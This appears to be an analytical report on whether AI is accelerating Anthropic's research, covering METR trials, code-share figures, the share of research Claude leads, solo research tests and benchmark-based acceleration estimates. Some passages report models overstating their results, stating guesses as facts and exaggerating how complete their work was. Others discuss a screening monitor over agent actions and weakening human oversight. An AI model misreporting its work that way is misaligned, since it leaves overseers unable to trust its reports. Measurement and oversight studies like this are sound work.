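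The trial is weak evidence of how fast programmers are with the AI of late 2026. It used the models of early 2025, when coding agents were much weaker, and METR no longer treats the slowdown as current. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, covering more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks where they could use AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. These central estimates correspond to speedups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, but both intervals include no effect.

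METR thinks these results are probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take them 20 hours but take AI two. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had barred them from using AI.

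Suppose a developer has ten tasks, eight of which take ten hours each with or without AI. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. All ten would take 120 hours without AI and 84 with it, a speedup of about 1.4. If the developer keeps the two quick ones out of the trial, METR will measure no speedup. The developer could also come to believe in a much larger gain than 1.4, because two of the tasks went ten times faster and those are the ones people would remember.

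METR judged that these selection effects involved only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so some people may have dropped out because of the lower pay. It is less clear which way other problems skewed the estimate. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, or chose different kinds of tasks because they had it. METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound for these developers, and only very weak evidence of how much they had sped up since early 2025.

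Their reluctance to work without AI is informative, but it doesn't show that AI saves them much time. One developer compared going back to working without it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. People take taxis because they are less tiring as well as faster. Developers who now read an agent's code instead of writing their own may likewise feel much less strain, and mistake some of that relief for saved time.

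If we use the first trial to correct the estimates from Anthropic's staff, the result depends on what kind of error we assume. The developers in the trial thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast but were working about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing by that factor turns the Mythos estimate of 4 into 2.7 and the October estimate of 12 into 8. We could instead assume that people always overestimate the share of time they save by 40 percentage points, about as much as the developers did. A speedup of 12 means saving about 92 per cent of the time. Subtracting 40 points leaves 52 per cent, which is a speedup of about 2, and the same correction turns 4 into roughly 1.5. A trial with 16 developers and the models of early 2025 can't show which correction is better, or whether either applies to people at Anthropic who spend their days directing agents.

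## What Anthropic's records show about Claude's share of the work

Company records avoid part of this problem, because logging who wrote a line of code doesn't require anyone to imagine how the week would have gone without Claude. In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence besides its surveys. Anthropic has since published counts of the code Claude writes and an estimate of how much of the company's research Claude leads. Both have risen very fast. However, they measure how much of the work Claude does, and a company can hand over a lot of work without its models improving much faster, especially if that work wasn't limiting its progress.

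### Who writes the code

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into the shared version everyone uses. The share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025.

Press accounts put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at either 80 or 90 per cent. Fortune (2026) used the lower figure, while The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains both. The 80 per cent figure comes from counting the lines merged to production that Anthropic's software could attribute to Claude. The 90 per cent figure is an estimate that the company's leaders have given in public, and it includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers its count conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines and because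 other programs, rather than people, generated some of the remaining code.

A researcher who tests an idea on a small model may write a script, run it a few times and never merge it. The count of merged code therefore leaves out much of the code closest to the experiments that METR's interviewee described. The only figure that includes this code is an estimate.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024, the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models began to work unattended for longer. Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, and it's hard to think of anything other than Claude that would explain the increase.

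Together, the two figures suggest that 80 per cent is too low. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and merges 800 now. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of those, the engineer would still be writing 160 lines a day, more than their entire output in 2024. Engineers probably don't write more code by hand now that they have Claude, and one employee said in an internal discussion that they had not written any for about five months. If Claude wrote 90 per cent, the engineer would be writing 80 lines a day, which is more plausible.

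Other companies are also using AI to write more of their code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google. Anthropic's figure is 80 per cent, but the companies may count differently, so Google doesn't necessarily rely on AI less.

### Why lines of code overstate the gain

Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure measures quantity, not quality. There are several reasons to agree.

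An author writing for Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably become less than twice as productive, because people can easily use AI to produce a lot of very low-value code, like the dashboards in the earlier example. It would be naive to infer that engineers had become ten times as productive because they wrote only a tenth of the code.

Anthropic gives an example of work that would not have happened without Claude. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which other programs use Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were presumably useful, but Anthropic might well have assigned someone to them already if they had been worth four years of an engineer's time. They made the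 company's service more reliable, which is different from making its next model better, and a company-wide count of code includes both kinds of work.

Mistakes can also add to the count. If Claude writes a 500-line program that works, the count goes up by 500. If the program has a fault and Claude merges another 200 lines to fix it, the count goes up by 700, though the company ends up with the same working program. An engineer who replaces 500 clumsy lines with 100 good ones improves the code but adds very little to the count.

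Code output is also growing outside Anthropic. Anthropic notes that GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is developed, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026. That is a pace of about 14 billion a year, though few people would say that the world's software is improving 14 times as fast.

If Claude's code were worse than what people used to write, the true gain would be smaller still. Anthropic says the code was somewhat worse in late 2025, was about as good by the time of the June article, and should be better within a year. These are staff impressions, and the company acknowledges that its employees don't all agree.

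Anthropic has more systematic evidence on whether the code works. It sorts Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, and another copy of Claude judges whether the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Given little more than some text and access to the cluster, Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days. The benefit to research is much clearer here than with the API fixes, because experiments can't finish while their jobs keep crashing.

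The improvement is probably too large to be just an artefact of the method, but the exact rate is less certain. Claude may judge its own kind of work too generously, and Anthropic notes that changes in what people ask for can move the rate in the short term. The company also reports that staff correct or take over from Claude less and less often. This could be because Claude makes fewer mistakes, but it could also be because staff check less carefully. Chan and colleagues warn that people may start giving instructions to coding agents without supervising their work.

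Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before the change can be merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and estimates that it could have stopped roughly one in three of the bugs that people missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. People still review code too, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

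### How much of the research Claude leads

A count of code doesn't show whether an engineer told Claude exactly what to write or let Claude decide what to build. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced a measure intended to capture this difference. It is one of three measures; the other two cover how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute.

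The measure uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Anthropic judges how people and Claude divide the work in each part of its AI R&D, then reports how much of the total belongs at each level of the scale. At one level Claude collaborates with people, at a higher level it leads, and beyond that it works fully autonomously. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that AI moves from collaborating to leading when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as the direction of the research.

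In the earlier example of near-duplicate web pages, Claude would be collaborating if a researcher chose the question and designed the test while Claude wrote and ran the code. Claude would presumably be leading if the researcher only asked for better training data, and Claude decided to look at duplicates, chose the tests and worked out what to try next. The researcher might still check in now and then and decide whether to use the result, whereas fully autonomous work would not need anyone to do this.

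Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI R&D in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work and did not work fully autonomously in any part that Anthropic measured.

The first two percentages add up to more than 100, so they must overlap. The simplest explanation is that the 90 per cent includes all work in which Claude at least collaborated. If so, Claude led about a quarter of the work, people led about two thirds with Claude's help, and Claude had a smaller role than collaborator in the rest, which was under a tenth.

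Whether 26 per cent is a lot depends on how the company weighs different kinds of work. Suppose a research group spends half its time on one large project, led by a person, and splits the other half equally among ten small ones. If Claude leads five of the small projects, it leads 45 per cent of the projects but only 25 per cent of the work by time. If the large project is also the most likely to improve the next model, Claude's share by value could be much lower than 25 per cent.

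It is also hard to judge whether Claude or a person is leading the work. A researcher may approve Claude's plan after reading it closely or after a glance, and the session log could look much the same. A person who set the goal months ago may still be the reason the work is worth doing. Many such cases are debatable, and a company has some reason to count more of them as led by Claude if it wants to show rapid progress, or fewer if it wants to avoid alarming regulators. Borderline cases can't easily explain the jump from 1 to 26 per cent, unless the people classifying the work changed how they did it.

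The share of work Claude leads may be a poor measure even if Anthropic sorts everything correctly. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that the fraction of work done by AI is fairly useless as a measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose Anthropic did 100 units of research in March and Claude led one of them. By August, staff have added 34 units of Claude-led work that they would not have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 134 units, or 26 per cent, although people still lead all 99 units they led in March.

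This is an extreme case. The staff who spoke of "signs of life" had seen Claude move towards more autonomous work in parts of model training, so Claude has probably taken over some of the old work too. But we can't tell from Claude's share how much of the rise came from that.

### What METR's assessment adds

Bot Mutiny lists AI usage among the internal data that METR reviewed, along with benchmarks, training compute and headcount. If Anthropic's researchers had barely used Claude, AI could hardly have caused the company's acceleration. They clearly use it a great deal, so AI could be the cause, but heavy use doesn't establish that it is.

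METR's published estimate that progress has doubled comes from benchmark scores, so it neither confirms nor depends on the 80 per cent and 26 per cent figures. Anthropic counted no fully autonomous work in August, which roughly agrees with METR's finding about autonomy in the core of model training.

METR's description of Claude as mainly an assistant can be consistent with Anthropic's claim that Claude leads a quarter of the work. People would still lead roughly three quarters, and Claude may lead mostly in less important areas. METR's judgment usefully qualifies Anthropic's percentage because it concerns the most important parts of training, whereas the percentage covers AI R&D as a whole.

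### Extending the trend to 2027

Todd extrapolates Anthropic's automation data to forecast that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes the forecast as agreeing with other forecasting methods. The figures for March and August give a rough idea of how much the forecast depends on the shape of the curve.

If Claude's share keeps growing by five percentage points a month, Claude would lead half of the work around the start of 2027, about three quarters by June, and all of it by about November. These dates are close to Todd's.

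New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve instead, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the limit. On the simplest such curve, the ratio of work Claude leads to work it does not lead grows by a constant factor each month. That ratio was 1 to 99 in March and 26 to 74 in August, so it doubled about once a month. If it kept doing so, Claude would lead half of the work by around October 2026 and 90 per cent by about January 2027. METR, which was at Anthropic until late October, still described Claude mainly as an assistant. That is only weak evidence against the faster curve, since METR was not using Epoch's scale.

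Neither curve allows for the remaining work being harder to hand over. If it is, Claude's share could rise quickly to 60 or 70 per cent and then stay there until models have better judgment. In the example where all the growth came from new work, Claude could lead 90 per cent of the work only if staff added about 890 units to the original 100, and people would still lead the same 99 units as in March.

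Anthropic recorded no fully autonomous work in August, so Todd had no trend in it to extend. Forecasting that nearly all of the work will be autonomous by the end of 2027 therefore also requires assuming that people will soon stop steering work once Claude leads it. They might, if checking Claude's decisions rarely changed anything. But a company might also keep a person in charge of expensive training runs long after Claude could manage them, because a mistake would cost so much.

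The trend also depends on what AI companies decide to do. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated to slow down, as its chief executive has proposed. Extrapolating the trend gives little reason to predict one particular month over another, but it is still more useful than ignoring the trend. After a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in five months, it is hard to be confident that Claude will still be leading only a minority of the research in late 2027.

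### Compute for research

In a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12 per cent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because, when work advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that work as capabilities work.

The higher share for AI-run research may mean that safety projects are easier to hand over to Claude, or that people who work on safety hand over more. It doesn't show that Claude prefers safety research. A single week is also a small sample, so one large experiment could change the percentages noticeably.

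If the total includes the AI-run research, the two figures also imply that this research used at most about half of the company's research compute that week. If it had used more, 12 per cent of its compute would have exceeded 6 per cent of the total. The limit is lower if any of the research run by people was safety work, and it does not apply if Anthropic measured the two shares on different kinds of compute.

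The split between safety and capabilities doesn't show how Anthropic divides its compute among testing ideas, training the final models and running the agents. That breakdown is needed to judge how tightly a shortage of chips limits the company's research. Anthropic describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI R&D, which is probably right because chips are easier to count than decisions. The company also plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these.

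### What better counts would include

In March 2026, before Anthropic published either set of figures, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI R&D. They argue that companies should use the metrics in combination, because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. Their paper is a useful guide to what is missing from code counts and shares of work.

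One of their metrics is the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. It would help with the problem of how to weight different kinds of work, because a company could report separately whether Claude decides which large training runs to launch. If Claude led half of all research but made none of those decisions, people would still control the direction of the company's models, which might not be true if it led only a tenth of the research but made those decisions.

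Another measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, instead of wages. If AI is replacing researchers' labour, this share should rise. It would also rise if the company bought more chips to train a larger model, so interpreting it would also require data on headcount and how compute is distributed.

The paper also recommends reviewing how well people have overseen AI, including how often they missed its mistakes. Anthropic has published a related figure, the share of its agents' actions that a screening system blocked. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, and the system checked every action before an agent could take it. The system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or at least 21,000. This rate doesn't measure how many harmful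 or mistaken actions got through, since it could be low because the agents behaved well or because the screen was too lenient.

A security screen may also miss research mistakes. An agent that compares two models on slightly different data has broken no rule, but it may lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Staff might not notice either. One Anthropic employee said that when everything breaks, they sometimes realise they no longer know what they have been doing.

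A record of how researchers spend their time might be the most useful addition for measuring how much Claude speeds up research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their week coding, and now spend a tenth of it coding and a fifth checking what agents have done. That frees a fifth of their week for other work. If checking takes two fifths, they have saved no time, although Claude writes most of the code in both cases. They may still get more done, because they can check far more code in an hour than they could write. Chan and colleagues consider time allocation somewhat harder to track than headcount or compute, but they suggest that third parties could build the time-tracking software, which would also let companies collect the data in the same way.

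## How well Claude does research when tested alone

Company records show what Claude and Anthropic's staff achieve together. When a project goes well, it is often unclear whether Claude would have finished it without help after the first instruction. A controlled test can measure what Claude does alone. The tester gives the model a task, some tools and a limited amount of time or compute, lets it work without help, and scores the result, ideally against what people achieve on the same task.

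Tests from 2026 fairly consistently show that Claude is extremely good at research tasks that a program can score, but still worse than experts at tasks where it has to decide what is worth measuring or believing. Claude wasn't entirely alone even in these tests, because people chose the problem, decided what would count as success and usually checked that the task was possible. Those can be the hardest parts of real research.

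### A speedrun and a research report

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. Entrants rewrite the training program, for example by changing the rule that adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text, or the way the chips share the work. METR gives Claude a more constrained version, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. Each training run ends with a number, so an agent can make progress even if most of its ideas are bad, by trying changes and keeping only those that improve the number.

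METR uses another task, Sunlight, to see whether an agent can carry out open-ended research and write a report on it. In a hypothetical case, a researcher asks an agent why a new model follows long instructions less reliably than the old one. The agent has to decide what counts as following an instruction, pick a fair set of cases, notice if the grader is making mistakes, and judge when the evidence is strong enough. It has no score that rises when it makes one of these choices well. It could write flawless code, run every experiment correctly and still produce a convincing report that answers the wrong question.

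Training probably explains part of the difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Developers can't have a model practise choosing research directions as quickly as it can practise speedruns.

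### METR's evaluations of the Mythos models

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, some focused on R&D, to get a quick upper bound on what the model could do, but the tasks did not provide one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. It still sometimes misread nuanced instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

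METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not "fully and reliably automate R&D" on frontier projects that last several weeks. A model could fall short of that standard and still finish three-day projects alone, or a third of the longer ones. METR said it would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic to judge this more confidently.

When METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had access to the model for ten working days, during which it could read the model's reasoning. It ran the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, Sunlight and LMCA, a test of conceptual reasoning that uses a set of rated arguments.

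Anthropic published METR's findings in the Mythos 5.1 system card. The model generally outperformed public models. It was markedly better at the speedrun than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for such tasks. On Sunlight and LMCA, which required the most judgment, Mythos 5.1 performed below expert level. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model.

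METR repeated its conclusion about projects lasting several weeks and explained why a strong speedrun result doesn't change it. In much of AI R&D, feedback is less frequent and more expensive than in a typical evaluation. A team that can afford only three large training runs in a quarter has to predict which three will be most useful and devise cheap tests that give early warning of a failure, rather than try 200 changes and keep the ones that work. METR suspected that Mythos 5.1 was not yet good enough at this, but still expected it to speed researchers up noticeably and automate limited parts of their work.

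METR (2026) recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, the day Anthropic released the model. It called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results a tester can check. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance in the speedrun and on what Anthropic told it in a questionnaire and an interview. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D, but said it was uncertain.

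METR tested the version that its acceleration assessment calls "Model 3 Early". METR therefore had some direct experience of an unreleased model when it wrote the assessment, although Brinsa reports that the assessment itself relied on interviews and records.

Over these three evaluations, METR first called Claude's progress roughly on trend and later described a substantial step up on verifiable tasks. Its judgment on full automation barely changed. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, although METR approved the final text.

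Full automation may also be the wrong thing to look for, since METR itself argues that research can speed up well before it is fully automated. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI R&D, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development.

### Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

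Successive speedups multiply, so two changes that each double a program's speed make it 4 times as fast, and six make it 64 times as fast. Measured in doublings, the researcher achieves two and Claude a little under six, so Claude is not 13 times as good as the researcher even though its speedup is 13 times as large. The researcher could presumably get further with more time, too. Anthropic's real training code also probably has much less room for improvement, because its engineers have already worked hard to make it fast. Still, the increase in Claude's speedup from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year is very large, and Anthropic reasonably calls Claude superhuman at this part of research.

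Claude had much more freedom in a safety research project that Anthropic published in April 2026. A team of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Anthropic measured how much of the gap each method closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those scores are 60 and 80 on some test, a method that gets the strong model to 70 has closed half the gap. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who worked for about a week.

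The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, compared with perhaps 80 for two people working for a week. But their compute cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. They proposed and tested hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. Nobody directed the individual steps, so this work is closer to an autonomous contribution than anything else in Anthropic's article.

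However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which rewarded closing the gap in that particular setting. A researcher would want a method that also works on the next Claude, but an agent that has only the score to go by has little reason to prefer one. (The two researchers' methods might not have transferred any better.)

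Anthropic also tried to measure judgment directly. It collected 129 moments from Claude Code sessions in which a researcher investigating a problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, took an unhelpful approach before returning to a useful one. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview 64 per cent.

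Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better. Suppose Claude and a researcher are equally good, each choosing well 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Claude will then have the better idea in 80 per cent of the moments when the researcher chose badly. So Claude could score 64 per cent and still have worse judgment than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, though with 129 moments, chance could shift either score by about eight points.

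### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested models on a task closer to the core of AI R&D (Owen, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and they ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results when they wrote them up. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

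Fable 5 looks far more capable in a speedrun. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a related version of the contest. Fable 5 did best, closing 81.7 per cent of the gap to the human record. Its scores imply it had closed about 41 per cent after the first day, and it needed more than a week to reach its final score.

The same model made most of the progress needed to match the best human result on one task and almost none on the other. One likely reason is that speedrun entrants publish their tricks, so many of them may have been in the model's training data, whereas Epoch chose a method that could not have been. An agent can also do well in a speedrun by accumulating small improvements, which may not help much on a task that requires a new idea.

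Epoch compared the models with a human method that had worked, and most ideas researchers try fail, so the 2 per cent figure doesn't mean that Claude is a fiftieth as good as a researcher. An ordinary researcher with the same budget might well have achieved nothing. Anthropic's comparison of next steps favours Claude, because it looked at moments when people had gone wrong. A fairer test would give people and Claude the same new problem, as Anthropic did in the safety project.

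In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. The original authors may also have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions, though this meant they could more easily recognise a result that looked sound but wasn't. The study dates from July, so newer models might do better, but its agents had much the same strengths and weaknesses that METR saw in Claude.

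### What METR can still measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12 hours. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. Claude may finish a 16-hour task much sooner than a person would, although Anthropic describes it as able to "work for" that long.

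METR released new results on public models on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

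The failure to design a useful evaluation is particularly relevant because designing evaluations is part of AI R&D and METR's staff do it for a living. How bad the result is depends on how often the staff would accept a colleague's proposal, since experts also reject many of each other's ideas. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

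Time horizons are also less precise than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all too high, or all too low, by about as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, a model's horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then have a true value of about 7 hours or about 37.

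Even an accurate horizon may not apply to work inside a company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam used extrapolations instead of METR's direct measurements, and the data don't come from Anthropic, so the exact ratios may differ for Claude. But a large gap is plausible, because tasks at work often lack the clear instructions and scoring method that benchmark tasks have.

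### Claude on Anthropic's real problems

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold that a model would cross if it could fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The system card for Mythos 5.1 describes an internal test relevant to this threshold, CoBench, which is built from problems that the company's engineers solved. Claude gets the code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at the time, and has to find the root cause. Another model grades its answer against the cause that people identified.

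Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent on this test, which is built from the company's own problems. Mythos 5.1 scored lower than that. It also scored slightly lower than Opus 5, possibly because it ran shorter investigations, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

Anthropic also collected cases from daily use in which Mythos 5.1 did worse than a skilled researcher would have. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims or ignored key instructions. It sometimes kept repeating actions that weren't working.

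These faults do far more damage when nobody checks Claude's work. Suppose Claude makes a serious mistake in one step out of 20, and a project has 40 steps. If Claude works alone, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of finishing with no serious mistakes left in the work. If a researcher catches nine in ten of the mistakes as they happen, the chance rises to about 82 per cent. So Claude could be an excellent assistant even if it does poor research on its own.

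The tests suggest that Claude is better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which ones matter, which fits the role that staff described to METR. The staff who saw "signs of life" in training work may have been looking at the parts where an agent can quickly measure whether a change has helped, as in a speedrun.

The word "assistant" describes Claude's role in the safety project less well, because Claude designed the experiments as well as running them. Claude may be able to work alone more often than the word suggests, if someone can find a good way to score the results. Researchers would then spend more time writing scoring rules, and would have to make sure that a high score meant a worthwhile result.

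Anthropic argues that research taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire, like explaining why a joke is funny. It concedes that today's training methods might not be enough. The improvement in Claude's next-step choices supports the argument a little, but better results on tasks like Sunlight would be stronger evidence, because those tasks were not chosen from cases where a researcher had made a mistake.

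## How much faster Anthropic's models improve and how much METR credits to AI

METR estimates that Anthropic has improved its models about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. It measured this with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmark scores into one scale and covers Claude models from early 2024 onwards. Tests of Claude working alone don't show how quickly the models are improving, because a model that does poor research on its own can still speed up the people who use it. METR also guessed that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The public can check some of the reasoning behind the estimated rate, but almost none of the reasoning behind AI's share.

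### How AECI works

A benchmark can no longer track progress once models solve nearly all of its tasks. Developers then move to a harder one, and they rarely run old models on it. Comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 therefore requires putting scores from different benchmarks on the same scale.

AECI does this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, and picks the values that best account for the scores. In the simplest version of the method,

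chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model should solve half of a benchmark's tasks if its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and about 88 per cent if its ability is two units higher.

Suppose an old model scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and 12 per cent on a hard one. The hard benchmark is then about two units more difficult. If a new model scores 50 per cent on the hard benchmark, its ability is about two units above the old model's, even if nobody ran the new model on the easy one. The index converts these units into points.

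Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic combines this data with Epoch's public data, but few scores link the two, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with public ECI scores. This shouldn't much affect METR's main result, which compares Anthropic's models with each other on Anthropic's scale.

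The method works worst for models that solve almost everything. In the formula above, raising a score from 50 to 51 per cent takes an extra 0.04 units of ability, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent takes 0.7. A few badly written questions can therefore greatly change a very strong model's estimated ability. Bot Mutiny reports that METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. The recent rate of improvement depends on the newest models, which are the hardest to place on the scale.

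### Measuring the change in pace

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one for the earlier period and one for the later, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR's comparison also involves two periods, from March 2024 to October 2025 and from then on. (Cotra describes the earlier period as twelve months, but Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both give March 2024 as its start.)

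For the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. The post reports a recent trend of about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at its old pace, in the year to October 2026.

METR gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the ratio. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty about which models belong in the fit. That could matter a good deal, because a company makes only a few leading models a year, and adding or dropping one can change the slope of the fitted line. An analyst also has to decide whether to include smaller models. In one of the redrawn charts, dprkay left out Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models.

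The result is even more sensitive to METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. Suppose a new model solves ten tasks that the previous one could not. If those tasks range from slightly to far too hard for the old model, the new model is much better. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement would have been enough to solve all ten. Alternative assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

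A factor of 1.1 would mean that progress had barely accelerated, while 2.9 would mean that its pace had almost tripled. Judging by the benchmark scores alone, Anthropic has probably sped up, but it is far from certain that its pace has doubled.

### Why the internal models matter

A single jump can also make a line steeper. Suppose Anthropic's models kept improving at 15 points a year but gained an extra eight points when the company introduced the larger Mythos models. They would gain 23 points that year, which looks like an acceleration of about 1.5 times. The next year they would gain 15 points again.

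Telling a one-time jump from a lasting change requires looking at later models, and outsiders had few of these. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it, so a chart of public models would not include it.

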